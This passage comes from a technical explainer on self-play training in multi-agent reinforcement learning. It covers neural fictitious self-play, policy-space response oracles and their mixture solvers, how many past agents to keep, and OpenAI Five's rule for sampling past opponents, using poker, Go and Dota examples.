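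Sampling helped in the larger games tested. XFP was clearly better in ordinary Leduc, which has six cards, but learned more slowly than fictitious self-play in a version with 60. In a game equivalent to the last betting round of Limit Texas Hold'em, with realistic beliefs about which cards each player held, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. Exploitability here is the sum of what a best-responding opponent could win from each of the two players.

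### Two networks and two memories

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, turned this method into neural fictitious self-play. Each agent has a best-response network, which estimates the value of each action, and an average-policy network, which imitates the best responses the agent has used so far. No snapshots are stored. The agent learns as follows:

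1. At the start of each game, it picks the best-response network with probability η, called the anticipatory parameter, and otherwise the average-policy network. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1 for Leduc.
2. It records every step of the game in the first memory, which holds the latest 200,000 steps and overwrites the oldest.
3. If it is playing its best response, it also adds each situation and the action it took to the second memory, which holds 2 million records.
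4. It trains the best-response network on the first memory and the average-policy network on the second, while play continues.

The first memory can be short because the opponents play mostly from their average-policy networks, so even recent games give the agent practice against an approximation of all their past play.

The second memory has to represent the agent's whole history but is too small to hold it, so Heinrich and Silver use reservoir sampling to keep a fair sample. Once a memory with room for K records is full, the nth record overall enters with probability K/n and replaces a stored record chosen at random. Every record so far then has the same chance of being in the memory. After 10 million records, a memory of 2 million holds about a fifth of the records from each hour of training.

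The choice of η is a compromise. With η at 0, agents would never play their best responses, so the average-policy network would have nothing new to imitate. At 1, they would always play their newest policies against each other, as in naive self-play. At 0.1, each agent trains against a mixture of 90% average policy and 10% current best response. Including the best response also shifts the opponent's average slightly in the direction it is already moving, which can make fictitious play more stable.

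### What happened at poker

In Leduc, neural fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.06, averaged over the two players. XFP typically needs about 1,000 rounds of exact calculation to reach that level. The figure for Timbers and colleagues' Leduc agent was 2.39.

Heinrich and Silver then changed one component at a time. In the test most relevant to archives, they replaced the reservoir with a sliding window, so that the average-policy network learned only from recent behaviour, and training diverged. Raising η to 0.5 made progress stall, and a reservoir that favoured recent records gave noisy results.

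Heinrich and Silver also trained agents with DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method. These agents always played their newest policies, while a second network recorded their average behaviour without influencing play. Heinrich and Silver tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the best. The newest policy was highly exploitable, and the recorded average did not approach equilibrium either. They attribute this to the training data, which came from a narrow range of situations that shifted as the newest policy changed. As in the game where rock wins 2 points, averaging the policies afterwards did not make up for training against the wrong opponents.

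Limit Texas Hold'em is a far larger game. The final agent lost to the top three programs from a 2014 computer poker competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, each plus or minus about 9. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750 and experts typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games, so the two smaller losses are modest. But Heinrich and Silver report only head-to-head results for Hold'em, not exploitability, which would measure how much an opponent trained to beat the agent could win.

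The Hold'em agent also did not weight its past equally. Once its reservoir of 30 million records was full, each new record had at least a 25% chance of replacing an old one. At that minimum rate, half of the stored records are replaced after about 83 million new ones have been offered to it. Good play therefore does not always require keeping the entire past with equal weight. In a separate test in Leduc with exact calculations, giving each new response a constant weight made exploitability level off instead of continuing to fall. Smaller weights led to lower final exploitability but slower learning at first. Heinrich and Silver suggest that a small archive whose members are regularly replaced might have the same problem, since replacing a member of a small set is like giving a new response a large weight.

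### Snapshots or one averaged network

A developer can represent past agents by storing snapshots or by distilling them into a single average-policy network, as neural fictitious self-play does. Distillation requires a reservoir of training records, which can take up more space than the snapshots would. Heinrich and Silver's Hold'em networks each have about 1.9 million weights, or 7.5 megabytes at the usual precision. Their reservoir's 30 million records would fill about 1.1 gigabytes even at one bit per input, as much as 150 snapshots. In that case, distillation would save storage during training only if the archive held more than about 150 snapshots. Once training ends, the developer can delete the reservoir and keep one network.

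The greater saving is in training time. An agent that plays 9,000 games against opponents drawn uniformly from 900 snapshots meets each one about ten times, which may be too few to learn how to beat it. Qin, Pang and Yu raise this objection to archives in general in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019). An average-policy network combines the old policies into one opponent, but the agent still rarely meets their less common tactics. AlphaStar's developers kept the snapshots and used prioritized fictitious self-play, which gives more games to opponents that are hard to beat.

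Snapshots reproduce the mixture of past agents more faithfully than an average-policy network does, because each one plays exactly as it did when the developer saved it, and drawing one for each whole game gives the intended mixture. The network only approximates that mixture, and is likely to be least accurate in situations that seldom appear in its memory. It can also go wrong if its input leaves out its own earlier moves. For example, if half of the past agents turn left twice and the other half turn right twice, a network without a record of its first turn will pick the second at random, and half of its games will follow a route that no past agent took.

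Qin and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their agent keeps its old policies as frozen sub-networks and trains only a new sub-network and a selector, which chooses which sub-network to use at each decision. They report that it forgets less than a single network on a three-card poker game, a treasure hunt on a grid and a small real-time strategy game. Each new sub-network makes the agent larger, so they limit the number.

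Snapshots also make it easier to investigate a problem later. With an archive, a developer can fill in the payoff table, find the first agent that lost to a given opponent, or leave out a faulty agent and recompute the mixture. An average-policy network gives only one row of results for the entire past, so a developer can see that the average loses to some opponent but not when an agent could last beat it. A developer who prefers distillation for training can still save an occasional snapshot for testing, at 7.5 megabytes each for networks of this size.

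## Training against a computed mixture of past agents

Fictitious play can change its mixture of past agents only by adding more agents, but a developer with a payoff table can calculate the right proportions directly. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) builds a general training method on this idea, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle is any procedure that returns a best response, and in PSRO it is usually reinforcement learning.

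### The loop

PSRO starts with a small archive, such as a single agent that acts at random, and repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored agents against each other and fill in the payoff table.
2. Compute a meta-strategy from the table, which is a probability distribution over the stored agents. The rule for computing it is the meta-strategy solver.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from that distribution, one for each game.
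4. Freeze the new agent, add it to the archive and return to step 1.

If the two players have different roles, each role has its own archive, and step 3 trains a new agent for each role against the other role's mixture.

The next table shows the loop in rock-paper-scissors, starting from an archive that holds only rock. The meta-strategy is the Nash equilibrium of the archive, and the best responses are exact.

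| Round | Archive | Equilibrium of the archive | Best response | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | all rock | paper | +1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | all paper | scissors | +1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | any hand | 0 |

The first two rounds are the same as in naive self-play, because paper beats rock and so gets all the weight. In round 3, naive self-play would train against scissors alone and return to rock, whereas PSRO trains against an equal mixture of the three agents. Nothing can beat that mixture, so the loop ends with three stored agents. In the variant where rock wins 2 points against scissors, the same three agents are enough, and the solver computes the correct mixture directly.

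This is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, with trained policies in place of single moves. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium. Each round either adds a new move or shows that no move in the whole game improves on the current mixture, in which case the archive's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the whole game. In the worst case, the archive has to include every move, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Step 2 is fast in zero-sum games because linear programming solves the table, but nobody knows an efficient method for games in general.

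### Choosing the mixture

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are the same loop with different solvers. The next table gives the weights that three solvers would assign to the five snapshots from the earlier payoff table example.

| Meta-strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the latest agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | naive self-play |
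| Equal weight | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | fictitious play |
| Equilibrium weight | 33% | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | double oracle |

A fourth option is to put all the weight on an opponent that is still learning. This is independent reinforcement learning, in which two agents train at the same time and each treats the other as part of its environment.

Equilibrium weighting reduces the number of training games by leaving out agents that the others make redundant, but the new agent then gets no practice against them. Suppose that snapshot 6 trains against snapshots 1, 4 and 5 and learns to beat each of them in 80% of games, but loses 80% of its games to snapshots 2 and 3. Once these results are in the table, the equilibrium puts one third of its weight on each of snapshots 3, 5 and 6, so the next agent has to learn to beat snapshot 3. The loop therefore corrects this kind of gap only after producing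 an agent that has it, and a developer who deploys only the newest agent could deploy one with such a gap.

Lanctot and colleagues similarly warned that best responses to an equilibrium may cope badly with situations that no equilibrium strategy leads to. In games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players, the new agent may also adapt too closely to one of several equilibria. They therefore guaranteed every agent a minimum share of the games. With m agents and an exploration rate of γ, each agent gets at least γ/m of the games, so a rate of 0.4 gives each of five agents at least 8%.

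Their own solver, projected replicator dynamics, combines this floor with the replicator dynamic. If x and y are the two players' mixtures and A is the first player's payoff table, the share of agent k changes at the rate

dxₖ/dt = xₖ[(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy].

The bracket is agent k's score against the opponent's mixture minus the average score of the player's own mixture. After each small step, the solver moves the mixture to the nearest one in which every agent has at least its minimum share. Of the rates tried in tests on Leduc poker, 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability and 0.1 gave the highest winnings against a fixed opponent.

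### Partners from other training runs

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how far agents adapt to the particular partner they train with, an effect they called joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents by independent reinforcement learning in several runs that differed only in their random seed. They then had player 1 from each run play 100 games with player 2 from every run and recorded their combined score. If D is the average score for pairs from the same run and O is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss from changing partners is (D − O)/D.

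The main test was a game of laser tag on a grid, in which each agent sees only the area around it. An agent that hits the other twice with a light beam scores a point and sends the other agent to a new starting position. Lanctot and colleagues compared independent learners with deep cognitive hierarchies, their parallel approximation to PSRO. This method trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, and the test used ten. Level 0 acts at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of agents from its own level and below.

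| Map | Independent, same run | Independent, different runs | Loss | Hierarchy, same run | Hierarchy, different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Medium | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Large | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

The losses in this table are calculated from the average scores. Lanctot and colleagues report losses of 62.5% and 8.2% for the medium map, which do not match their averages. With either set of figures, independent learners did far worse when paired with unfamiliar agents, especially on larger maps, and agents from the hierarchy lost much less.

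Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the large map, the loss was 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten. Using the top-level agent alone instead of the whole mixture raised the loss to 15% on the small map and 27% on the medium map, but lowered it to 12% on the large one.

Training against a mixture lowered scores in two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching destinations. Independent learners lost almost nothing when they changed partners in these games, so there was no problem to solve. The hierarchy's agents scored 5% and 17% less than the independent learners, even with partners from their own run.

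The experiment shows that varied opponents make agents less dependent on one partner, but it does not show that the mixture has to be computed. Lanctot and colleagues did not test agents trained against an equally weighted archive, and those agents might have done as well. Also, the combined score measures how often two agents tag each other, not which is stronger.

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and the hierarchy with neural fictitious self-play in Leduc poker. PSRO and the hierarchy became less exploitable faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower exploitability. They suggest this is because PSRO draws one complete policy at the start of each game, whereas the average-policy network in neural fictitious self-play can learn a more accurate mixture of actions for decisions late in the game. PSRO and the hierarchy won more against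 weak fixed opponents, perhaps because their agents had trained to exploit particular opponents' mistakes.

### Training each agent on the opponents it beats

Double oracle stops training new agents once some mix of archived agents is an equilibrium of the full game, which can happen too soon. In the disc game, an equal mix of three evenly spaced agents ties with every possible agent, so training stops even if each of the three beats the next only narrowly.

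Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the rectified Nash response to keep such a population improving. In each round, it trains a new version of every agent that has a positive weight in the equilibrium. Each agent trains against only the agents it beats or ties with, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. Rock, for example, trains against rock and scissors but not paper. In the disc game, this moves all three agents outwards, so each beats the same opponent by a wider margin. Training them against the opponents they lose to would move them inwards and make them more alike.

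In the disc game, each agent also becomes easier to exploit on its own as it moves away from the centre. The method therefore suits a developer who will keep and use the whole population, but not one who wants a single robust agent.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the rectified Nash response on two games. One was Colonel Blotto, with 10 coins and three areas. The other was Differentiable Lotto, in which each player places servers on a plane to attract nine customers, who prefer the nearest servers. They gave four methods the same number of best-response trainings and compared the resulting populations using relative population performance. The rectified Nash response did better than equilibrium weighting, equal weighting and self-play on both games and over a wide range of training budgets.

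Equal weighting performed about as well as equilibrium weighting, and it needs no payoff table. Balduzzi and colleagues did not count the computation needed to fill in the table in their comparison, because their populations were small. If they had, equal weighting would have done better than equilibrium weighting on these two games.

### Where the loop goes wrong

The guarantee for double oracle requires exact best responses, but reinforcement learning provides only approximate ones. When a new agent fails to beat the mixture, either the archive already contains an equilibrium or the training has failed, and the payoff table is not enough to tell which. Training each agent from scratch makes failure more likely, because each one has to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues avoided restarts by training all levels of their hierarchy at once, while Balduzzi and colleagues started each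 new agent from an existing one. A later method, neural population learning (NeuPL), represents the population with a single network, so the agents share what they have learned.

The payoff table also grows quickly. With n players and K agents for each, it has Kⁿ entries, so 100 agents per player means 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. In the hierarchy, each training process instead keeps a running estimate of how well each agent scores and updates it from sampled games. Storage for these estimates grows as n²K², which is slower than the table's growth only with three or more players. The processes also work from slightly outdated copies of each other's agents, and Lanctot and colleagues suspect this is why the hierarchy levelled off early in two-player poker.

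Exploitability can also rise from one round to the next. Suppose a game has three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 90%, and A beats C in 60%. The archive starts with A.

| Archive | Equilibrium mixture | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all A | 0.10 | all A | 0.10 |
| A, B | all B | 0.40 | ⅔ A, ⅓ B | 0.07 |
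| A, B, C | ⅔ A, ⅙ B, ⅙ C | 0 | ⅔ A, ⅙ B, ⅙ C | 0 |

In the second round, B beats A and gets all the weight in the mixture, although C can exploit B far more than any opponent can exploit A. A developer who stopped there would have been better off keeping A. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A-PSRO* that the equilibrium mixture of an archive can be more exploitable than one of the agents in the archive.

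Anytime PSRO, a 2022 variant, avoids this by choosing the mixture in the fourth column, which minimizes the most that any opponent could win, including opponents outside the archive. Its exploitability cannot rise as the archive grows, because the old mixture is still available. In practice, the developer has to train an outside opponent alongside the mixture to find its weaknesses, and that opponent may miss some.

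Hu and colleagues instead move the archive's equilibrium mixture a small step towards the pure strategy that most improves the mixture's worst result. They prove that such a step exists unless the mixture is already an equilibrium of the full game. But finding it means searching through all the pure strategies, which is impossible when each strategy is a neural network.

The loop can also miss strategies. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that earns 0.4 against each of the other three. Always playing this fourth strategy is the equilibrium. If the archive starts with rock, the rectified Nash response adds paper and scissors and then stops. Rock, for example, trains against an equal mix of rock and scissors, where rock earns 0.5 and the fourth strategy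 only 0.4. Ordinary equilibrium weighting finds the fourth strategy because it earns 0.4 against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, while each of those three earns 0. Perez Nieves and colleagues add that the AlphaStar team found it more important to fix agents' weaknesses than to build on their strengths.

Perez Nieves and colleagues reward each new agent for being different as well as for winning. They measure a population's diversity as the expected size of a random subset, drawn so that similar agents rarely appear together. A near-duplicate therefore adds almost nothing to the measure. In tests on dozens of games with strong cycles, they report exploitability at least as low as that of other PSRO methods, and lower in most games. Hu and colleagues object that greater diversity does not guarantee a less exploitable archive. Balduzzi and colleagues had earlier suggested training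 against random mixtures of opponents, which they expected would eventually uncover every missing strategy.

### Testing an agent before adding it

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that part of the difficulty comes from relying on the payoff table. For any solver that uses only the results among stored agents, and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies on which PSRO with that solver either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. Such solvers include equal weighting, equilibrium weighting and projected replicator dynamics.

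They construct such a game one strategy at a time. Each new strategy beats all the earlier ones and is a best response to the solver's current mixture, but not to any of its previous mixtures. The last strategy beats all the others and is therefore an equilibrium by itself, but PSRO reaches it only at the end. With 100 strategies, the solver needs at least 99 rounds, while Zhang and colleagues show that a different choice of mixtures can reach the equilibrium of a similar game in three. But choosing those mixtures requires knowing results against strategies not yet in the archive.

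Their method, Global PSRO, estimates some of this missing information by testing several candidates before adding one:

1. It forms a pool of mixtures of the stored agents. An ordinary solver supplies one, and the others are random.
2. It trains a best response to each mixture, using one network that takes the mixture as part of its input.
3. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the archive would be with that response added. It does this by looking for the archive's least exploitable mixture while training an outside opponent against it.
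4. It adds the response that would leave the archive least exploitable, along with the outside opponent from that test.

The measure in step 3 is population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stored agents can achieve. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker (a three-card game), Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and two sizes of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for a series of prizes. All methods played the same total number of steps, and Global PSRO's total included the steps it spent testing candidates. The next table shows the estimated population exploitability on the largest game, 13-card Goofspiel. AlphaRank is a solver based on which agents would remain if a population kept switching to better responses.

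| Method | After 19 million steps | After 77 million | After 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSRO with AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with equilibrium weights | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

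Global PSRO ended with about a third of the exploitability of the next best method shown. It also did better than the other solvers on Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and the smaller Goofspiel. Equilibrium weighting matched or slightly beat it on Kuhn poker, where a small archive soon covers most of the game. Equal and equilibrium weighting performed similarly, as in the experiments by Balduzzi and colleagues.

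These figures are averages of only four runs, and on 13-card Goofspiel they come from trained opponents, because the exact calculation requires too much computation. They are also noisy. Between 77 and 96 million steps, Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084, although true population exploitability cannot rise when the archive only gains members.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Performance fell most when they chose among the candidates at random, or when they used only the ordinary solver's mixture, which left no candidates to choose from. Replacing the estimates in step 3 with exact values helped only a little, so rough estimates were good enough for choosing between candidates on these games. The work covers only two-player zero-sum games. Population exploitability is harder to compute with more players or partly shared interests, and they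 leave that case open.

### Solvers written by a language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, kept the original loop and searched for a better solver. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. The language model wrote only the rule for mixing agents, whereas in some other work language models write the agents' policies as code.

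The search began with equal weighting. Each candidate program contained two solvers, one to choose the training opponents and one to choose the final mixture. Its score was the exploitability of that mixture after 100 rounds of PSRO on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. Li and colleagues then tested the winning program on 14 other games, including larger versions of these four and variants of Blotto and Battleship.

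The winner, SHOR-PSRO, is based on regret matching, which plays each agent in proportion to how much better the player would have done so far by always using it. SHOR-PSRO adds a preference for the agents that currently score highest and reduces this preference over the first 75 rounds. It also rewards diversity and uses different settings for the two solvers.

Li and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Removing regret matching typically made exploitability on the held-out games about 19 times as high. Removing either the preference for high scorers or the gradual changes in settings lowered it slightly, so neither had helped on those games.

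They then wrote a simpler solver by hand, PM-PSRO, which gives every agent an equal share at the start and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate each agent's expected score against the opponent's current mixture.
2. Subtract the average score of all the agents in the archive, and add the result to a running total for each agent.
3. Set the agents' shares in proportion to their totals, with no share for an agent whose total is negative.

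The output is the average of the mixtures from all the repetitions, and the number of repetitions grows with the archive. In the game where rock wins 2 points, the first repetition puts all the weight on rock, and the second puts one third on rock and two thirds on paper. The same solver chooses both the training opponents and the final mixture.

On the held-out games, PM-PSRO typically had about 13% lower exploitability than SHOR-PSRO. Both ranked in the top three on all 18 games when compared with equal weighting, equilibrium weighting, AlphaRank, projected replicator dynamics and ordinary regret matching. Li and colleagues report that the new solvers had the lowest exploitability on 12 of the games.

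These results come from easier conditions than most developers face. Li and colleagues tested only games with fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations. They used exact best responses and exact payoff tables, so they did not test how well the solvers work with imperfectly trained agents or noisy results. The solvers come from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and many of the test games belong to the same families as the training games. No proof shows that PM-PSRO converges, and the worst-case theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies to it as well because it uses only the payoff table. Li and colleagues did not compare their solvers with Anytime PSRO or Global PSRO, which use information from outside the archive. A developer could use PM-PSRO as the ordinary solver in step 1 of Global PSRO.

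## Which past agents to keep, and how often to play them

PSRO calculates its mixture of opponents from a payoff table. When filling in such a table is impractical, a developer needs simpler rules for deciding which snapshots to save and how often to play them. The number of snapshots needed depends on how many styles of play the game allows at each skill level.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proposes that the games people enjoy have a common shape. If height represents a strategy's overall strength, and width represents how much strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles, the shape looks like a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles each beat some rivals and lose to others. It narrows again towards the top, where skill matters more than style.

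The middle can be enormously wide, because players can use their early moves as a code. Suppose each player in Go begins by placing 180 stones in its own half of the board. The order of the stones can represent any of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, so the players can exchange numbers, look up on a prearranged list which of them should win, and have the loser resign. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even in noughts and crosses, 47 strategies can have any such pattern. These strategies are weak, and nobody trying to win would use them, but they show that no archive can cover every cycle in a game. The paper concludes that adding agents merely because they lose in new ways is unlikely to help.

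### When a population is large enough

One of the paper's proofs concerns a simplified game made of layers, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth strategy that beat the other three. A learner that remembers only its last opponent could cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without finding the fourth strategy, but a learner that had to beat all three at once could do so only with the fourth.

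The proof applies to a population of fixed size in which each new agent must beat every current member and then replaces one of them. A new agent cannot come from a lower layer than the best member, and it cannot already be in the population, because it would have to beat itself. If new agents keep coming from the same layer, the population eventually contains that whole layer, and the next agent has to come from a higher one. Progress is therefore guaranteed if the population is as large as the layer of its best member or, when all its members are below the widest layer, as large as the widest layer. A smaller population is sometimes enough. In the example, rock and paper alone are enough, since scissors cannot beat rock.

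This gives developers a reason to start with a strong agent, such as one that has learned from human games or searches ahead. Such an agent starts above the widest part of the top, so it needs fewer opponents to keep improving.

Real games do not divide into such neat layers, so the paper replaces them with Nash clusters. The first cluster contains every strategy with positive weight in the equilibrium of the whole game. Removing those strategies and computing the equilibrium of the rest gives the second cluster, and so on. When a game has several equilibria, the paper uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. If the five snapshots from the earlier example were the whole game, snapshots 1, 4 and 5 would form the first cluster, snapshot 3 the second, and snapshot 2 the third.

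Snapshot 1 belongs in the first cluster even though its average win rate is only 35%, because it is the only snapshot that beats snapshot 5. A developer who kept the three newest snapshots, or the three with the highest average win rates, would delete snapshot 1.

The corresponding theorem for clusters is that if a population contains a complete cluster, any agent that beats every member of the population comes from a higher cluster. The proof uses the fact that a cluster never loses on average to a lower one when both sides choose their mixtures well. If the new agent came from a lower cluster, that cluster could beat the complete one by always playing the new agent, which contradicts this fact. If it came from the complete cluster, it would already be in the population and would have to beat itself. The theorem holds even if the developer keeps no weaker agents and doesn't know that the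 population contains a complete cluster.

The guarantee has two limits. First, it requires the new agent to beat every member of the population, whereas reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average result. Snapshot 5 averages 65% against the first four snapshots but loses to snapshot 1, so it fails the theorem's condition even though it would pass a test based on averages. Second, as *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* points out, the theorem covers only one step. After that step, the population contains one agent from a higher cluster, but not necessarily the whole cluster.

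### What happened as populations grew

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* tested how population size affects learning in nine games. Eight were board games, mostly on small boards, such as Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, Connect Four and noughts and crosses. For each of these, up to 2,000 agents were created by varying how far a search program looked ahead and which random choices it made. Some of these agents tried to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game, and their results filled in the payoff table. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which the paper used the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's training.

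In this test, learning meant choosing agents from the table. The population began with the weakest agents. At each step, the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Choosing the weakest such agent made the test harder, since a lucky jump to a very strong agent would have hidden any cycling.

Small populations cycled in all nine games. Larger ones became stronger but then got stuck in cycles too. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, the population reached the strongest agents in almost all the experiments, although each new agent only had to beat the population on average.

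The researchers ran the same test on artificial games. In a game where Elo ratings determine every result, a population of one was enough. In the disc game, populations of every size they tried kept cycling. An agent's average result against a population there equals its result against a single agent at the population's average position. Unless that position is at the centre, half of the disc beats it, so there is always another agent to switch to and no strongest agent. Colonel Blotto also lacks the spinning-top shape. Its clusters keep growing as play improves, because a strong player has to mix over more and more ways of placing the same coins.

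The paper explains why a limited archive can work but gives no way to calculate the critical size in advance. Finding the size of the widest layer requires going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. The StarCraft II result also reflects how AlphaStar's developers trained their agents. Later agents had trained to beat the early ones, so the early ones look as if they were trying to lose.

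### Human chess players

Search programs may play differently from people, so *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* repeated the test on human games from Lichess and FICS. The researchers grouped players into rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and filled the payoff table with the average result between each pair of bands. Cycles were most common among bands rated between 1300 and 1700 and rarer above and below. With the same replacement rule, populations of 50 or more bands reached the top. The clusters were never much larger than 50, but the smallest population that worked did not always match the largest cluster.

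These results support the spinning-top shape only weakly. A rating band combines thousands of players, so it averages out differences in style. If there were no games between two bands, the researchers used the result that Elo ratings predict. Those predictions contain no cycles, and missing games are most likely at extreme ratings, where there are few players. The narrow ends of the top could therefore come partly from missing data. The figure of 50 also depends on how the researchers divided the ratings, so it is not a recommended size for an archive of chess programs.

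### Variety, not copies

These proofs require the archive to cover different styles. Extra copies of the same style do not help, and they can do harm if the developer draws opponents with equal probability. One candidate for the next agent might win 80% of its games against snapshot 4 but only 20% against snapshot 1, while another wins 60% against each.

| Archive | First candidate's average | Second candidate's average |
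|---|---|---|
| One copy each of snapshots 1 and 4 | 50% | 60% |
| Snapshot 1 and nine near-copies of snapshot 4 | 74% | 60% |

With the larger archive, training favours the candidate that loses to snapshot 1. The developer could avoid this by keeping only one snapshot from each group whose rows in the payoff table are nearly the same, or by giving each group a single share of the training games to split among its members.

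Variety can also come from outside the archive. Warchalski, Radojevic and Milosevic (2020), in *Deep RL Agent for a Real-Time Action Strategy Game*, trained several agents in parallel against one another in a card-based battle game. They also drew both players' decks at random before each match, so the agents had to handle many different situations.

### When to save a snapshot

Saving a snapshot at fixed intervals is simple but fills the archive with near-copies when the agent changes slowly. The alternative is to save a snapshot only when the agent beats the archive by some margin. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* shows how sensitive this can be. The researchers used PSRO to train agents for about 12,000 games of repeated rock-paper-scissors, and added each agent once its win rate against the current mixture passed a threshold.

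| Win rate required | Games used to measure it | Agents in the archive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 332 |
| 75% | 30 | 139 |
| 85% | 30 | 1 |
| 75% | 45 | 19 |
| 80% | 45 | 1 |

In two of these runs, the archive never grew beyond the initial agent. That agent's network had random weights, so it probably played close to randomly, and no opponent can beat random play in this game much more than half the time. Many of the agents added at the lowest threshold probably passed by luck. An agent with a true win rate of 50% has about an 18% chance of winning at least 18 of 30 games, but only about 3 chances in 100,000 of winning at least 26. A safer rule is to use a moderate threshold, measured over several hundred games, and save a snapshot anyway if none has passed for a long time.

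### OpenAI Five's rule

The next decision is how often to play the snapshots. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rule that needs no payoff table. They used it to train OpenAI Five, which learned the five-a-side video game Dota 2 over ten months and beat the world champions in 2019. The rule works as follows:

1. The current agent plays 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions.
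2. Every 10 iterations of training, a copy of the current agent joins the archive. Its quality score, q, starts equal to the highest score already there.
3. The probability pᵢ of choosing past agent i is proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ.
4. If the current agent beats past agent i, qᵢ falls by 0.01/(N pᵢ), where N is the number of stored agents. If the past agent wins, its score stays the same.

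Suppose there are three stored agents, with scores of 0, −1 and −2. The next table shows how each agent's score and probability would change if the current agent beat it once. Each row is a separate case.

| Past agent | Score | Probability | Score after losing | Probability after losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 66.5% | −0.005 | 66.4% |
| B | −1 | 24.5% | −1.014 | 24.2% |
| C | −2 | 9.0% | −2.037 | 8.7% |

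C's score falls by 0.01/(3 × 0.09), or 0.037. Dividing by the probability makes C's score fall more per defeat than A's, which offsets the fact that C plays less often. Over many games, each score therefore falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent wins against that opponent. Opponents that the current agent beats less often gradually get a larger share of the games.

The rule responds slowly to forgetting because scores never rise. Suppose the current agent can no longer beat C but still beats A and B every time. C's score stays at −2, while A's falls by an average of 0.0033 per game against past agents. If no new snapshots are added, C becomes as likely an opponent as A after about 600 of these games. With 1,000 stored agents and the same gap in scores, it would take about 200,000 games.

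The probabilities also indicate how quickly the agent is improving. Early in training, old versions quickly dropped out of use, which Berner and colleagues interpreted as a sign of rapid improvement. Later, the probabilities spread over many more past versions, which suggested slower progress.

After beating the champions, OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against members of the public and won 99.4% of them, counting games that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them. These results are good evidence that people could not easily find weaknesses in the finished agent, but they do not test the rule for choosing opponents. Berner and colleagues explain that they settled many details of the system, including some large ones, without full tests because experiments were expensive. The 80% share may therefore be far from the best choice.

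### What a small share for the past can protect

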